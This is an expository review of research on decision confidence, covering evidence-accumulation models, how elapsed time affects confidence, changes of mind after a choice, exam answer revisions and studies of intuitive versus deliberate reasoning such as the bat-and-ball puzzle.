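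As a third solution, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen proposed in 2009 that the brain learns how often decisions turn out right for each combination of evidence and elapsed time. They tested monkeys, which can't rate their confidence but can bet on their decisions. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) describes the task. A monkey earned a large drop of juice for judging the direction of the dots correctly and nothing for a mistake, but on half the trials it could take a smaller, guaranteed drop instead. A monkey that takes the guaranteed drop presumably doubts its judgment. The bets suggested that the monkeys used both the evidence and the elapsed time.

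In more recent recordings, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025, *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*) found that shortly before a monkey makes a choice, neurons involved in accumulating the evidence carry information about whether that choice is correct.

### Why time should lower confidence

A change to the urn example shows why elapsed time matters. Suppose the friend has two pairs of urns. In the easy pair, one urn is 80% red and the other is 20% red. In the hard pair, they are 60% and 40% red, as before. The friend picks a pair at random, then one urn from it, and the reasoner wants to know whether that urn is mostly red.

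If she knew which pair he had picked, only the lead would matter, not the number of draws. Three more red balls than blue would make her 98.5% sure with the easy pair and 77.1% sure with the hard one. When she doesn't know the pair, three reds in a row make her 91% sure, but the same lead makes her only 85% sure after nine draws and 80% sure after fifteen. Her confidence is lower because a lead that takes longer to build is more likely to have come from the hard pair. Her probability for the easy pair is 65% after three draws and 14% after fifteen.

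Her confidence can therefore fall even though the balance of evidence hasn't changed. This is consistent with the martingale property because she expected the lead to grow, so a lead that stays the same is weak evidence against the option she favors.

The size of the penalty depends on what she believes about the mix of easy and hard problems. In the task that Calder-Travis and colleagues studied, a Bayesian's confidence rises and falls with

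X / (1 − γ + γt),

where X is the evidence for the chosen answer, t is the time in seconds, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much she thinks difficulty varies. If γ is 0, time makes no difference. If it is 0.5, ten units of evidence count as 10 when they took one second to gather, but as only 6.7 when they took two. If every drift is equally likely beforehand, the right quantity is evidence divided by the square root of time, as Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, note. With s = 1, a total of 1 would then justify 84% confidence after one second but 69% after four.

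Slower decisions can also warrant more confidence. People who are asked to be careful wait for more evidence, which the model represents by moving the bounds apart. In the earlier example, moving them from 1 to 1.5 raises the average decision time from 0.76 to 1.36 seconds and accuracy from 88% to 95%. So confidence should be higher when someone takes longer because she is being careful, and lower when she takes longer because the problem is hard. An experiment that mixes these two causes could find almost any relationship between time and confidence.

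### Does time itself lower people's confidence?

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen asked six people to judge whether dots were moving up or down, and let them watch for as long as they liked. Participants answered by looking at a bar above or below the dots, and looked further to the right along it to show greater certainty. They reported their choice and confidence with a single eye movement, so no new evidence could come in between the two.

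For motion of the same strength, all six viewers were less confident in their slower decisions. Among decisions that took the same time, they were more confident when the motion was stronger. They were also more confident in fast mistakes than in slow ones. On some trials, the researchers repeated exactly the same dots, and slower decisions still got lower confidence, so chance differences between the displays couldn't explain the result.

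This doesn't prove that time itself matters, because slow decisions are also less accurate. The researchers therefore looked for a way to lengthen decisions without making them less accurate. In a second experiment with five viewers, they ran the dots backwards for 160 milliseconds on half of the trials with the weakest motion. The reversal, which no one noticed, replayed the frames just before it in reverse order to cancel the evidence they had provided.

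The reversal slowed decisions by about 223 milliseconds on average. It had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment had enough trials to detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points. Confidence fell by about as much as the extra time would predict.

The reversal was an imperfect way to add time without changing anything else. It could cancel the motion on the screen but not the random activity that had built up in the viewers' brains, and there was weak evidence that accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers calculated how much such a small loss of accuracy should reduce confidence, and in four of the five viewers confidence fell by more than that. Nearly all the viewers had practised the task extensively, and they heard a sound after every trial indicating whether they had been right. This gave them a good chance to learn how accuracy changes with time, but people making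 unfamiliar decisions may not have that chance.

Calder-Travis and colleagues tested 48 people who got no such feedback after individual trials. Participants saw two flickering patches of dots and chose the one with more dots on average. In some blocks they answered when ready, and in others they had to wait until the dots disappeared. The researchers compared ten versions of the drift-diffusion model on more than 30,000 confidence reports. In all ten, evidence the brain was still processing at the moment of choice could affect confidence, but the versions differed in whether drift varied, whether the decision bounds fell over time, and how confidence depended on elapsed time.

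Participants' confidence fell with time when they chose when to answer. When the experimenters set the time, longer viewing made participants more accurate but not noticeably more confident. The best-fitting versions of the model had a time penalty that was too strong for the task. The difference in average dot numbers was the same on every trial, and in the simplest of these versions drift didn't vary either, so a calibrated viewer would have ignored elapsed time entirely. Participants apparently judged their confidence as if some trials were much harder than others. The penalty cancelled the extra confidence they should have gained from seeing more.

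Hellmann and colleagues reanalysed four data sets from 84 people. In their model, confidence depends on accumulated evidence divided by a power of time, and an exponent of zero means that time has no direct effect. The model also has a second running total, for how clearly the person can see the stimulus. Letting the exponent differ from zero improved the fit convincingly in two data sets and more modestly in a third, which had only six participants. The fourth was inconclusive. Without the second total, support for a time effect persisted in only two of the four. In one data set, support for a time effect was strong even though response time and confidence were only weakly correlated, so a weak correlation is poor evidence that people ignore time.

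Together, these results make it likely that time directly affects confidence in simple choices, at least for many people. It is less clear how large the effect is or how well people adjust it to the task.

### Bounds that fall over time

Confidence may also be low in slow decisions because people demand strong evidence at first and settle for less as time passes. Researchers call this a collapsing bound. If the urn reasoner requires a lead of three for the first nine draws and a lead of two after that, she could decide on the tenth draw with 74% confidence. Had she drawn three reds at the start, she would have decided with 91% confidence.

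Lowering the standard can be the best policy when she doesn't know how hard the problem is. If she has drawn many balls and neither colour is far ahead, the urns are probably the hard pair. She will learn little from each further draw, and she could spend the time on a new problem. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (2018) adds that a strict deadline can also make lowering the standard optimal.

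Researchers disagree about whether people lower their bounds. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that they do, based on experiments in which 102 students judged streams of numbers or lines. In one session the students stopped the stream when they were ready, and in the other it stopped by itself after a comparable number of items. As the simulations had predicted, the students' confidence distinguished correct answers from mistakes better when they couldn't choose when to stop. When they could choose, their behaviour matched a collapsing bound, which the researchers regard as an efficient compromise between making good decisions and knowing how good those decisions are.

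*Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017) lists other studies that favour falling bounds, including one of monkeys judging moving dots, but contrasts them with a large reanalysis of human and monkey experiments. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* (2018) describes the support for falling bounds in humans as low or absent. Calder-Travis and colleagues also had mixed results. On data held back for testing, a model with falling bounds did about as well as the best fixed-bound model. A second analysis favoured fixed bounds for about three quarters of people, but its measure tends to favour simpler models.

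Different mechanisms can produce almost the same behaviour. If drift varies from trial to trial, slow decisions come mostly from trials with weak drift and are less accurate, as they would be with collapsing bounds. *Vision for the blind* (2020) reports simulated decisions with fixed bounds and a drift that changed within each trial. A model with collapsing bounds fitted these decisions better than one with fixed bounds, unless the models allowed for variation in the time spent on seeing and moving.

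Confidence reports could help to distinguish a fixed bound from one that falls over time. With a fixed bound, slow decisions rest on as much evidence as fast ones, so any loss of confidence must come from the elapsed time itself or from what happens after the choice. Slow decisions rest on less evidence if the bound falls. Someone can therefore have low confidence after a long decision either because the evidence arrived slowly or because she decided on less of it.

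### From moving dots to reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from two-option choices that people make in a second or two. Roger Ratcliff, who introduced the drift-diffusion model for memory tasks, often advised using it only for tasks that people complete in less than 1.5 seconds on average. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to slower and more complex decisions.

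The model may apply more widely. It already fits many results on memory and on choices between things people value, where at least some of the evidence comes from the person's own mind. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* (2019) reports that it may also suit slower tasks, though a constant bound becomes less plausible when a decision is long and difficult. The idea of adding up evidence was still useful in Rosenbaum and colleagues' study, where students could watch up to fifteen pairs of numbers at about two pairs a second. The argument about unknown difficulty doesn't depend on vision, so it applies to any reasoner who expects both easy and hard questions.

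But the model assumes that both answers are available from the start, and on an open-ended problem the right one may not come to mind until late. Steps in reasoning also depend on one another, unlike moments of watching dots. If the third line of a calculation is wrong, every later line may seem to support the wrong result. A single observation can also settle a question, as Naples did for Rome, and that is hard to describe as a small addition to a noisy total.

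Another problem is that more thinking may not supply new evidence. A viewer who keeps watching the dots receives new information from the screen, but a person who keeps thinking may recall the same fact in different words, or several facts that all come from one mistaken belief. If she counts each as fresh evidence, her total can reach a bound without her getting any closer to the truth.

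## Changes of mind after a first decision

In the drift-diffusion model, a decision is final once the evidence reaches a bound, but people sometimes reverse a decision moments after making it, without being told they were wrong or seeing anything new. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes work, begun in the 1960s by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt and his co-workers, showing that people reliably notice and correct their own slips in quick tasks. They do this less well when the thing they are judging disappears sooner, which suggests that they normally go on processing it after they respond. Rabbitt compared the evidence to votes in a committee that announces its decision before everyone has voted, so that later votes can show the decision was a mistake.

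### Catching a change of mind in mid-movement

In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) observed changes of mind in people's hand movements. Three people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and answered by pushing a handle to one of two targets about 20 centimetres away. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position, so the participants saw nothing new during the movement, which took about half a second. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on a minority it set off towards one target, then curved round to the other.

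Clumsiness could produce a few such paths, so the researchers also ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved together and the answer was obvious. Only two of those trials produced paths that counted as changes of mind.

Most switches corrected a mistake, though some changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. When two of them repeated the task after being told to go more slowly, their first choices were more accurate and they switched less often.

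People can hold information good enough to correct a decision without having used it in the decision itself, because signals from the eyes take time to affect a decision and the decision takes time to move the hand. Together these delays came to between 300 and 400 milliseconds, so the initial decision did not use the motion shown in the last third of a second before the hand set off.

The researchers could check this because the dots flickered at random, leaning slightly further left or right from moment to moment. Early leanings predicted the first choice, while those in the last few hundred milliseconds had little bearing on it. But when people switched, the late leanings favoured the direction they switched to. This counts against two other explanations: that people were reconsidering old evidence, or that they had pushed the handle the wrong way.

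### Why late evidence corrects more errors than it causes

In the simplest model that fitted all three people, evidence keeps accumulating after the first decision, starting from the bound it has just reached. The person switches if the total reaches a second bound, on the other side of zero, before a deadline. One participant first chose a direction when the total reached 13.2 units in its favour, and switched only if the total then moved to about 10 units in favour of the other direction.

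Participants changed their minds less often than they would have if they had waited for all the evidence and then picked whichever side was ahead, as someone who cared only about being right would do. Some also switched before all the evidence was in. Resulaj and colleagues suggest that people demand more evidence before switching because turning the hand round takes effort, especially late in the movement.

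The earlier drift-diffusion example, with drift and noise of 1 and bounds at 1 and −1, shows why switches tend to help. The viewer's first choices are right 88.1% of the time. Suppose another 0.35 seconds of evidence then arrives, and she switches if the total has changed sign. She reverses 13.6% of her mistakes but only 1.1% of her correct choices. The new evidence tends to raise the total, which moves it towards zero after a mistake, when it starts at −1, and further from zero after a correct choice, when it starts at 1.

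Because she makes far more correct choices than mistakes, the numbers of good and bad switches are closer than those percentages are. She switches from wrong to right on 1.6% of all trials and from right to wrong on 1.0%, which raises her accuracy to 88.7%.

### Changes of confidence

In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016) tested whether confidence changes in the same way. Participants reported both the direction of the dots and their confidence with a single movement to one of four targets. Left or right indicated the direction, and upper or lower indicated high or low confidence. Four people completed between 5,000 and about 9,000 trials each.

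Each of the four participants changed direction on between 0.7% and 4.0% of trials and changed their confidence on between 1.5% and 6.3%. For three of them, changes of direction clearly corrected more errors than they caused. The fourth changed direction so rarely that the difference could have been due to chance.

The late motion of the dots again predicted what people did. It supported the first choice when people's confidence rose, opposed it when their confidence fell, and opposed it more strongly when they switched to the other direction. A change of mind therefore looks like a larger version of an ordinary fall in confidence. A model with a single stream of evidence accounted for the first choice, the first confidence report and the later changes to both.

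This also affects how to read other experiments, because most ask for confidence after the choice, when the rating can include evidence that arrived too late to affect the choice. In this study, people's final confidence distinguished right from wrong first choices better than their initial confidence did. A researcher who had recorded only the first choice and the final confidence might have concluded that the participants had a separate ability to monitor themselves.

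### Signals in the brain after a choice

Murphy, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments*, reached a different view of where the late evidence comes from. They analysed electrical recordings from the scalps of 28 people who watched a rapid series of colour words. Participants were told to press a button for each word, unless it repeated the previous word or named the colour of its own letters, and to press a second button as soon as they noticed a mistaken press. They wrongly pressed on 43% of the trials that called for no press, and reported 68% of these errors.

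Earlier research had linked one signal, recorded towards the back of the head, with the accumulation of evidence. This signal built up before the first press. When people noticed an error, it kept building until it reached a fixed level just before the second press, and it built faster when that press came sooner. After correct presses and unnoticed errors, it faded. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the brain was gathering evidence that the first response had been wrong, rather than just continuing to weigh the two original options.

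They also found that a slow rhythm over the front of the brain grew stronger around the time of errors that people later noticed, and that it seemed to contribute to the later build-up. The word had typically disappeared more than half a second before people reported an error. So, on this account, people correct themselves using an internal error signal as well as what they saw.

Van den Berg and colleagues explained their data without such an error signal. Fleming (2016), in *Changing our minds about changes of mind*, suggests that both teams may be right, because their tasks differed. People who have already pressed the wrong button may depend more on an error signal than people who can still change course towards the other target. Behaviour alone might not show which explanation is right. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance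 monitoring*, simulated a process that continues the original accumulation of evidence and a separate one that tracks only whether the choice was right, and found that the two detected errors equally well.

Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula*, recorded from electrodes that doctors had implanted in the brains of 21 people with epilepsy to prepare for surgery. The patients judged moving dots without time pressure and answered with a computer mouse, switching targets in mid-movement on 9.6% of trials. In 13 of the 15 patients whose behaviour the researchers modelled, a model in which evidence keeps adding up after the first decision fitted better than one in which it stops.

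The recordings suggested that two brain regions have different roles. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, tracked confidence before the decision. Activity in the insula, which lies folded beneath the brain's outer surface, continued to track it afterwards. But no patient had enough responsive electrodes in both regions for a direct statistical comparison.

Activity before a switch also resembled activity before a first decision, so a change of mind may be a second decision made in the same way. This result is less secure because switches were rare, and the resemblance was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at recording sites that had behaved like evidence accumulators. The dots also stayed on the screen during the movement, so some of the late evidence was new, not just delayed.

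Late evidence can't explain every change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) observed changes that mostly followed slow first responses, unlike those in earlier studies, and proposed a different mechanism for them. Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need to be extended to cover changes that depend on remembering something or weighing the options in a new way.

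### Falls in confidence and the correction of errors

However the evidence arrives, a person who corrects a mistake must first lose confidence in the original answer. When there are two options, her confidence in them adds up to 100%, so she can't favour the second until her confidence in the first drops below 50%.

A fall in confidence is a useful but unreliable sign of an error. In the drift-diffusion example, the viewer's confidence is lower after the extra 0.35 seconds in 72% of the cases where she chose wrongly and 28% of the cases where she chose correctly. If her confidence could never fall after choosing, she would avoid these false alarms but would also keep every mistake that late evidence could have corrected.

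A rule against falls in ground-truth confidence would permit a correction, because the probability of the true answer rises as the person abandons the wrong one. It would penalise the earlier move towards the wrong answer, and any doubt about a correct one.

The reasoner can't limit herself to useful doubts, because she doesn't know which answer is true. In the example, the evidence that lets her correct 1.6% of her answers also makes her change 1.0% from right to wrong. If she ignored it, she would avoid those errors but lose the corrections. The same trade-off applies when a language model reverses an earlier step.

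### When high confidence blocks correction

Late evidence can correct a mistake only if the person gives it enough weight, and confident people may not. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people moving dots for about a third of a second, then asked which way the dots were moving and how confident they were. They then showed more dots and asked again. The second set always moved in the same direction as the first, and participants knew they could use it to improve their answer.

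To raise confidence without changing accuracy, the researchers made more dots move together in both directions. In one condition, 5% of the dots moved the wrong way. In the other, 15% did, and enough extra dots moved the right way to keep the task equally hard. Among the 28 people in the first study, this raised average confidence by only 2.4 percentage points, while accuracy stayed practically the same.

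The manipulation affected some people much more than others, and those whose confidence rose most also tended to show the largest drop in changes of mind, with a correlation of −0.69. The pattern recurred in two further studies of 23 and 25 people. The researchers couldn't choose who would respond to the manipulation, so the correlation doesn't prove that confidence caused the drop, although their other analyses also suggested that it did.

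A person with good reason to be confident should need stronger contrary evidence before she switches, so changing her mind less often isn't necessarily a bias. In the drift-diffusion model, this means the second round of evidence accumulation starts closer to the bound for her first choice. A biased person would also have a different drift, because evidence for her first choice would count for more than evidence against it. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects in their second study, and the change in drift was larger.

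In the third study, researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and trained a program to read from them which direction a person was leaning towards. After a confident choice, this signal responded strongly to a second burst that confirmed the choice and hardly at all to one that contradicted it.

Lapses of attention might account for part of this. Someone who is paying attention is more likely to get the first burst right and to read the second one well, which would look like a preference for confirming evidence. But lapses don't readily explain why contrary evidence had so little effect after confident mistakes.

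Such a bias can make a reasoner surer of a wrong answer as she gathers more evidence. Suppose urn B is the true one, but she has happened to draw three more red balls than blue and gives urn A 77%. If she weighs every ball properly, her log-odds for A will fall by 0.081 per draw on average. If she gives blue balls only half their proper weight, her log-odds for A will rise by about 0.04 per draw on average (0.4 × 0.405 − 0.6 × 0.203). Her rising confidence would look like progress to anyone who didn't know the answer.

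In the dots task the second burst was always informative, so ignoring it could only reduce accuracy on average. Rollwage and colleagues say the same bias might help when new information is distracting or misleading. According to earlier theories, favouring some evidence directs attention to where there is most to learn, or protects a decision against noise.

A Bayesian, too, may have grounds to discount some contrary evidence. If a source keeps contradicting something she has good reason to believe, she should suspect the source and give its later reports less weight. The reduction depends on how likely the source was to be unreliable initially, as well as how sure she feels.

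Someone can be reluctant to switch and still accurately estimate her chance of being right. The people moving handles reversed direction only when the evidence favoured the other option by more than a slight margin, probably to save effort.

### Changing answers in exams

Exams let researchers study slower changes of mind, because students can return to a question minutes later and their erased answers leave a record. The best-known study is Kruger, Wirtz and Miller's *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). In a later account, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that coders examined the psychology exams of 1,561 students at the University of Illinois and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. The new answers were therefore right about twice as often as the ones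 they replaced.

Other studies had similar results. Wirtz and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies, none of which found that changing answers made students do worse. *Reviewing and Changing Answers on Computerized Fixed-Item Vocabulary Tests* reports that people who could review their answers changed only 3.6% of them, with 2.25 changes from wrong to right for every change from right to wrong. Allowing review also made the test take 35% longer.

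Students mostly change answers they have come to doubt, so this evidence does not mean that they should change more answers indiscriminately. *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* (Kim, 2019) cites an earlier analysis in which changing helped the students who changed an answer but would have hurt those who kept theirs. A 2011 study that seemed to show harm from changing answers contained an error, which its authors later acknowledged.

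Kim instead asks whether reviewing one's answers helps. Answer sheets don't show whether a student reviewed an answer she left unchanged, but such a review couldn't have affected her mark on that question. So if more changes go from wrong to right than from right to wrong, reviewing must have helped the students who did it, on average, however many answers they reviewed and kept. Kim found that reviewing was generally beneficial in data from a statewide mathematics test.

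These records contain students' first and final answers but not their confidence in between. A student may switch because she remembers a fact, finds a hint in a later question or sees that she misread the first one. The exam results therefore support revising answers that one has come to doubt, but they don't show whether a student had already seen evidence that she hadn't finished processing when she first answered.

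Nevertheless, about three in four students believe that changing answers lowers their scores, according to Wirtz and colleagues. In a survey of staff at Texas A&M University, 55% agreed, and only 16% thought that changing answers would raise students' scores.

The researchers attribute this belief to regret. When people imagined losing a mark, they found the loss more foolish and avoidable if they had abandoned a right answer than if they had stuck with a wrong one. Regrets about switching are also easier to remember. In one experiment, students watched a mock game show in which a contestant either always switched or always stuck with the first answer. Both strategies produced the same number of right answers, but the students remembered sticking as more helpful.

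Confidence recorded at the time is a better guide than these memories. In *The instinct fallacy*, Feather, Zmuda and colleagues (2015) had undergraduates track their performance on each question during a real exam. One of the researchers describes the results in *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* (The Conversation). In the first of two studies, students marked each original answer as "known" or a "guess". Most of their revisions were right, but when they kept the answers they were least sure of, most were wrong. In the second study, which used a five-point scale, most of the answers students kept were right.

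The ratings therefore helped identify which answers were worth reconsidering. After the first exam, the vast majority of the students still said that an original answer was more likely to be right than a revised one, and even more said a teacher had told them so.

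## The first answer and the feeling that it is right

Most students in the exam studies trusted their first answers more than their revised ones. A widely used puzzle shows how a first answer can mislead. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + $1, so 2x + $1 = $1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

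A person who answers 5 cents may have thought of 10 cents and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. Shane Frederick published a short test of puzzles like this one in 2005. He believed that people who solved them had often considered the wrong answer first, partly because he saw it scribbled in the margins. Bago and De Neys note in *Fast logic?* (2017) that he didn't report how often this happened.

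Psychologists now study the question with the two-response method. A person sees a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind as fast as she can, and rates her confidence in it. She then sees the same problem again, takes as long as she likes, gives a final answer, and rates her confidence again. The two ratings can show whether her confidence rose from start to finish, but not how it changed in between. Some other experiments track those changes by collecting ratings throughout a solution.

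As in the Rome example, a rating is hard to interpret without the answer it belongs to. If someone switches her answer from 10 cents to 5 cents and rates her confidence at 80% both times, her probability for the correct answer has gone up by at least 60 points.

### Why some answers feel right

Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right, and distinguish it from confidence in the final answer. Valerie Thompson hypothesizes that this feeling controls how much more people think about their first answer, so that they keep it if it feels right and think again if it doesn't.

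In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook gave people several kinds of problem and found that those who gave their first answer a high rating for rightness spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it (described in Wang and Thompson, 2019, *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*). Later studies found the same pattern in other reasoning tasks.

The feeling that a first answer is right seems to come largely from fluency, the ease with which the answer comes to mind. Researchers usually measure fluency by response time. When Thompson and her colleagues split each person's first answers at that person's median response time, the faster half had higher ratings of rightness. They also gave people problems on which a simple shortcut was available. Answers that fitted the shortcut came faster and felt more right, and people rethought them less.

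Fluency is a reasonable cue if easy questions produce quick, correct answers. People judging moving dots were surer of their fast decisions, which were also more accurate. But 10 cents comes to mind quickly because $1.10 splits neatly into $1 and 10 cents, which has nothing to do with whether it solves the problem. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) suggests that people may take the ease of producing such an answer as a sign that it needs no further analysis.

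In many reasoning tasks, the feeling that an answer is right is a poor guide to accuracy. Wang and Thompson cite several studies in which people judged syllogisms, deciding whether a conclusion followed from two premises. These studies found only low correlations between confidence and accuracy. In one, people were more confident about syllogisms they could represent in a single way than about those that required considering several possibilities, but they were no more accurate.

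Fluency and the feeling of rightness usually change together, so it is hard to tell which makes people reconsider. Wang and Thompson tried to change the feeling alone. In each of four experiments, 64 people judged 32 syllogisms. After each answer they saw a question containing an irrelevant percentage, either high (80% or 90%) or low (10% or 20%). In two of the experiments they then rated how right their answer felt. They also said whether they would like another try at the problem to improve their score.

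The irrelevant numbers shifted the ratings but did not change whether people wanted to try again. People rated slow answers lower and were more likely to want another try after giving them. Wang and Thompson concluded that fluency probably explains why the feeling that an answer is right and the choice to reconsider it go together.

Another possibility is that the numbers changed only what people wrote down, not the feeling itself. Research on memory suggests that such numbers can sometimes affect behaviour as well. In an experiment that Wang and Thompson cite, high numbers made people more confident that they would remember pairs of words, and those people then chose fewer of the pairs to study again.

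Some psychologists think the signal to think again is partly emotional. On their account, an answer that comes easily brings a pleasant feeling, which influences whether slower thinking begins. If so, a confidence rating is only a report of whatever makes people stop or continue, and an experimenter could change the report without changing the cause. Wang and Thompson found results that fit this account, but they didn't measure emotion.

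### Where correct answers come from

The traditional explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle is a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, effortless kind and a slow, demanding kind. Fast thinking produces the answer 10 cents, and the person gets the right answer only if slow thinking corrects it. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized this theory. Under the theory, intuitions are often right, but on problems designed to mislead them, it predicts that most people who reach the correct answer first thought of a wrong one.

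Bago and De Neys tested this prediction on 419 people in four experiments, using two other kinds of problems that mislead intuition. In the base-rate problems, participants might learn that a group contained 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and that a randomly picked member was funny. They then had to say whether this person was more likely to be an accountant or a clown. Many people choose the clown. But accountants outnumber clowns 199 to 1, so the clown is the better answer only if being funny is more than 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants.

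The other problems were syllogisms in which logic and belief conflicted. For example, "all flowers need water" and "roses need water" don't imply that roses are flowers, although they are. Researchers call these conflict problems. Each person also solved control problems, in which the tempting answer was correct.

The method works only if the first answer is intuitive. In one experiment, Bago and De Neys just asked people to be quick. In another, they set a limit of three seconds, about as long as a separate group had needed to read the problem and click on any answer. In the other two, people had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while they answered, and in one of these they also had the three-second limit.

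Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, applied the method to trick questions. The best-known one asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark. Most people answer two, although the Ark was Noah's. Participants answered 20 questions, half of them distorted in this way, and could choose "This question can't be answered in this form". For the first answer, 100 people had five seconds while remembering a dot pattern, and another 100 had four seconds and a harder pattern.

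The table shows how often each combination of first and final answers occurred on the conflict problems and the distorted questions.

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms | Trick questions, 5 seconds | Trick questions, 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% | 16.7% | 22.5% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
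| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% | 62.9% | 64.2% |

Most people gave the tempting wrong answer and kept it, as the traditional theory predicts. But when people finished with the right answer, they had already given it at the start 74.8% of the time for base-rate problems and 87.6% of the time for syllogisms. None of the measures to prevent early deliberation reduced the proportion of problems that people got right both times.

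Guessing could account for some of this. Participants chose between two options, so anyone who guessed correctly and kept the answer would appear to have had a correct intuition. Bago and De Neys reply that people did much better on the control problems, and that each person tended to show the same pattern from one problem to the next. Still, 23% of first answers to the control syllogisms were wrong. If guessing caused all those errors and was equally common on the conflict syllogisms, it would explain about half of the correct first answers there. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the base-rate problems. These are upper limits, because some errors surely had other causes.

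People might also keep their first answer to seem consistent. Beucler and colleagues checked for this by giving the trick questions to 50 other people, who answered only once and had no time limit. Across all the questions, this group was right 63.9% of the time, about as often as people giving their second answer (64.9%).

Correct first answers were less common on the trick questions. Beucler and colleagues found that, on average across participants, 46.1% of correct final answers had been correct at first in the five-second experiment and 28.1% in the four-second one. Final accuracy was similar, at 35.9% and 34.4%, so people with less time at the start reached a larger share of their correct answers later. This suggests that some of the correct first answers in the five-second experiment depended on the extra second or the lighter memory load. The instructions had also warned participants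 that some questions were impossible to answer, which may have helped them notice the distortion quickly.

Good reasoning therefore means overriding intuition only for some people and some tasks. Beucler and colleagues cite similar results from a range of other reasoning problems and suggest that people who reason well often have accurate intuitions to begin with. A common explanation is that a rule someone once had to apply laboriously can become automatic with practice. Deliberation still matters, since it raised accuracy on the distorted questions from 13.3% to 34.4% in the four-second experiment.

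When someone starts with the right answer and high confidence, even a good confidence trajectory has little room to rise. The probability a person assigns to the true answer rises steeply only if she starts out wrong and corrects herself, which happened on just 10% of the base-rate problems and 6% of the syllogisms.

### Answers people keep and answers they change

Bago and De Neys asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each answer. On the conflict problems, when people kept their first answer, they were very confident in it both times, whether it was right or wrong. When they changed their answer, their first rating had been about 15 points lower. The first rating therefore predicted whether someone would change an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

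After taking as much time as they wanted, people were still about 15 points less confident in answers they had switched to than in answers they had kept on base-rate problems. On syllogisms, the gap had grown to about 20 points. People had also spent longer on the answers they changed, so in this case more thinking went with lower final confidence.

On conflict problems, people were more confident in the answers they kept than in the ones they changed, even though the changed answers were more often right. Among the base-rate ones, 76% of changed answers were right, compared with 35% of kept answers. For syllogisms, the figures were 63% and 47%. Part of the reason is that conflict problems are traps, and people don't know which problems are traps. On the control base-rate problems, 96% of kept answers were right, so it usually makes sense for people to trust an answer they still hold after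 reconsidering it.

In two earlier experiments with syllogisms, people were more confident after further thought than after a quick answer, but hardly more accurate. They were also more confident when the conclusion was believable than when it was neutral, although they were equally accurate in both cases. One explanation is that people decide quickly and then use the extra time to find reasons for their decision.

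A rise in confidence is justified only if accuracy rises as much. When people reconsidered their first answers to Bago and De Neys's conflict syllogisms, 6.0% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. These people were already overconfident, and they would have become more so if their average confidence had risen by more than 2.4 points.

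### Doubt behind wrong answers

People who are highly confident in a wrong answer may still have noticed a problem with it. *Biased but in Doubt* (De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman, 2011) examined whether people who fall for a conflict problem have some sense that their answer is questionable. In earlier research, people who gave the tempting answer to base-rate problems hardly ever mentioned the group sizes when they thought aloud. Yet brain scans showed more activity in a region associated with detecting conflict when people gave that answer than when they solved control problems. Critics could argue that this activity had no influence on people's thinking.

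De Neys and colleagues reasoned that if a conflict between the base rate and the intuitive answer influenced people, it should lower their confidence. They gave base-rate problems to 247 undergraduates, who were right on 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the controls. Even when they were wrong, they were about 10 points less confident on the conflict problems than on the controls. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared only the first problem each person solved, so it didn't depend on practice with both kinds.

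A second experiment used descriptions of people in the style of the Linda problem. Participants read, for example, that Bill is punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. Many judged it more likely that he is an accountant who plays in a rock band than that he plays in a rock band. This can't be right, because every accountant who plays in a rock band also plays in a rock band. The 147 students were right on only 24% of these problems, and they were again about 10 points less confident in their wrong answers than in their answers to control problems. The comparison of first problems was weaker here and fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

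The drop was smaller in younger people. Adolescents with an average age of 13 lost about 4 points on conflict problems, while those with an average age of 16 lost about 10. De Neys and colleagues had expected this, because the ability to monitor conflict is still developing in early adolescence.

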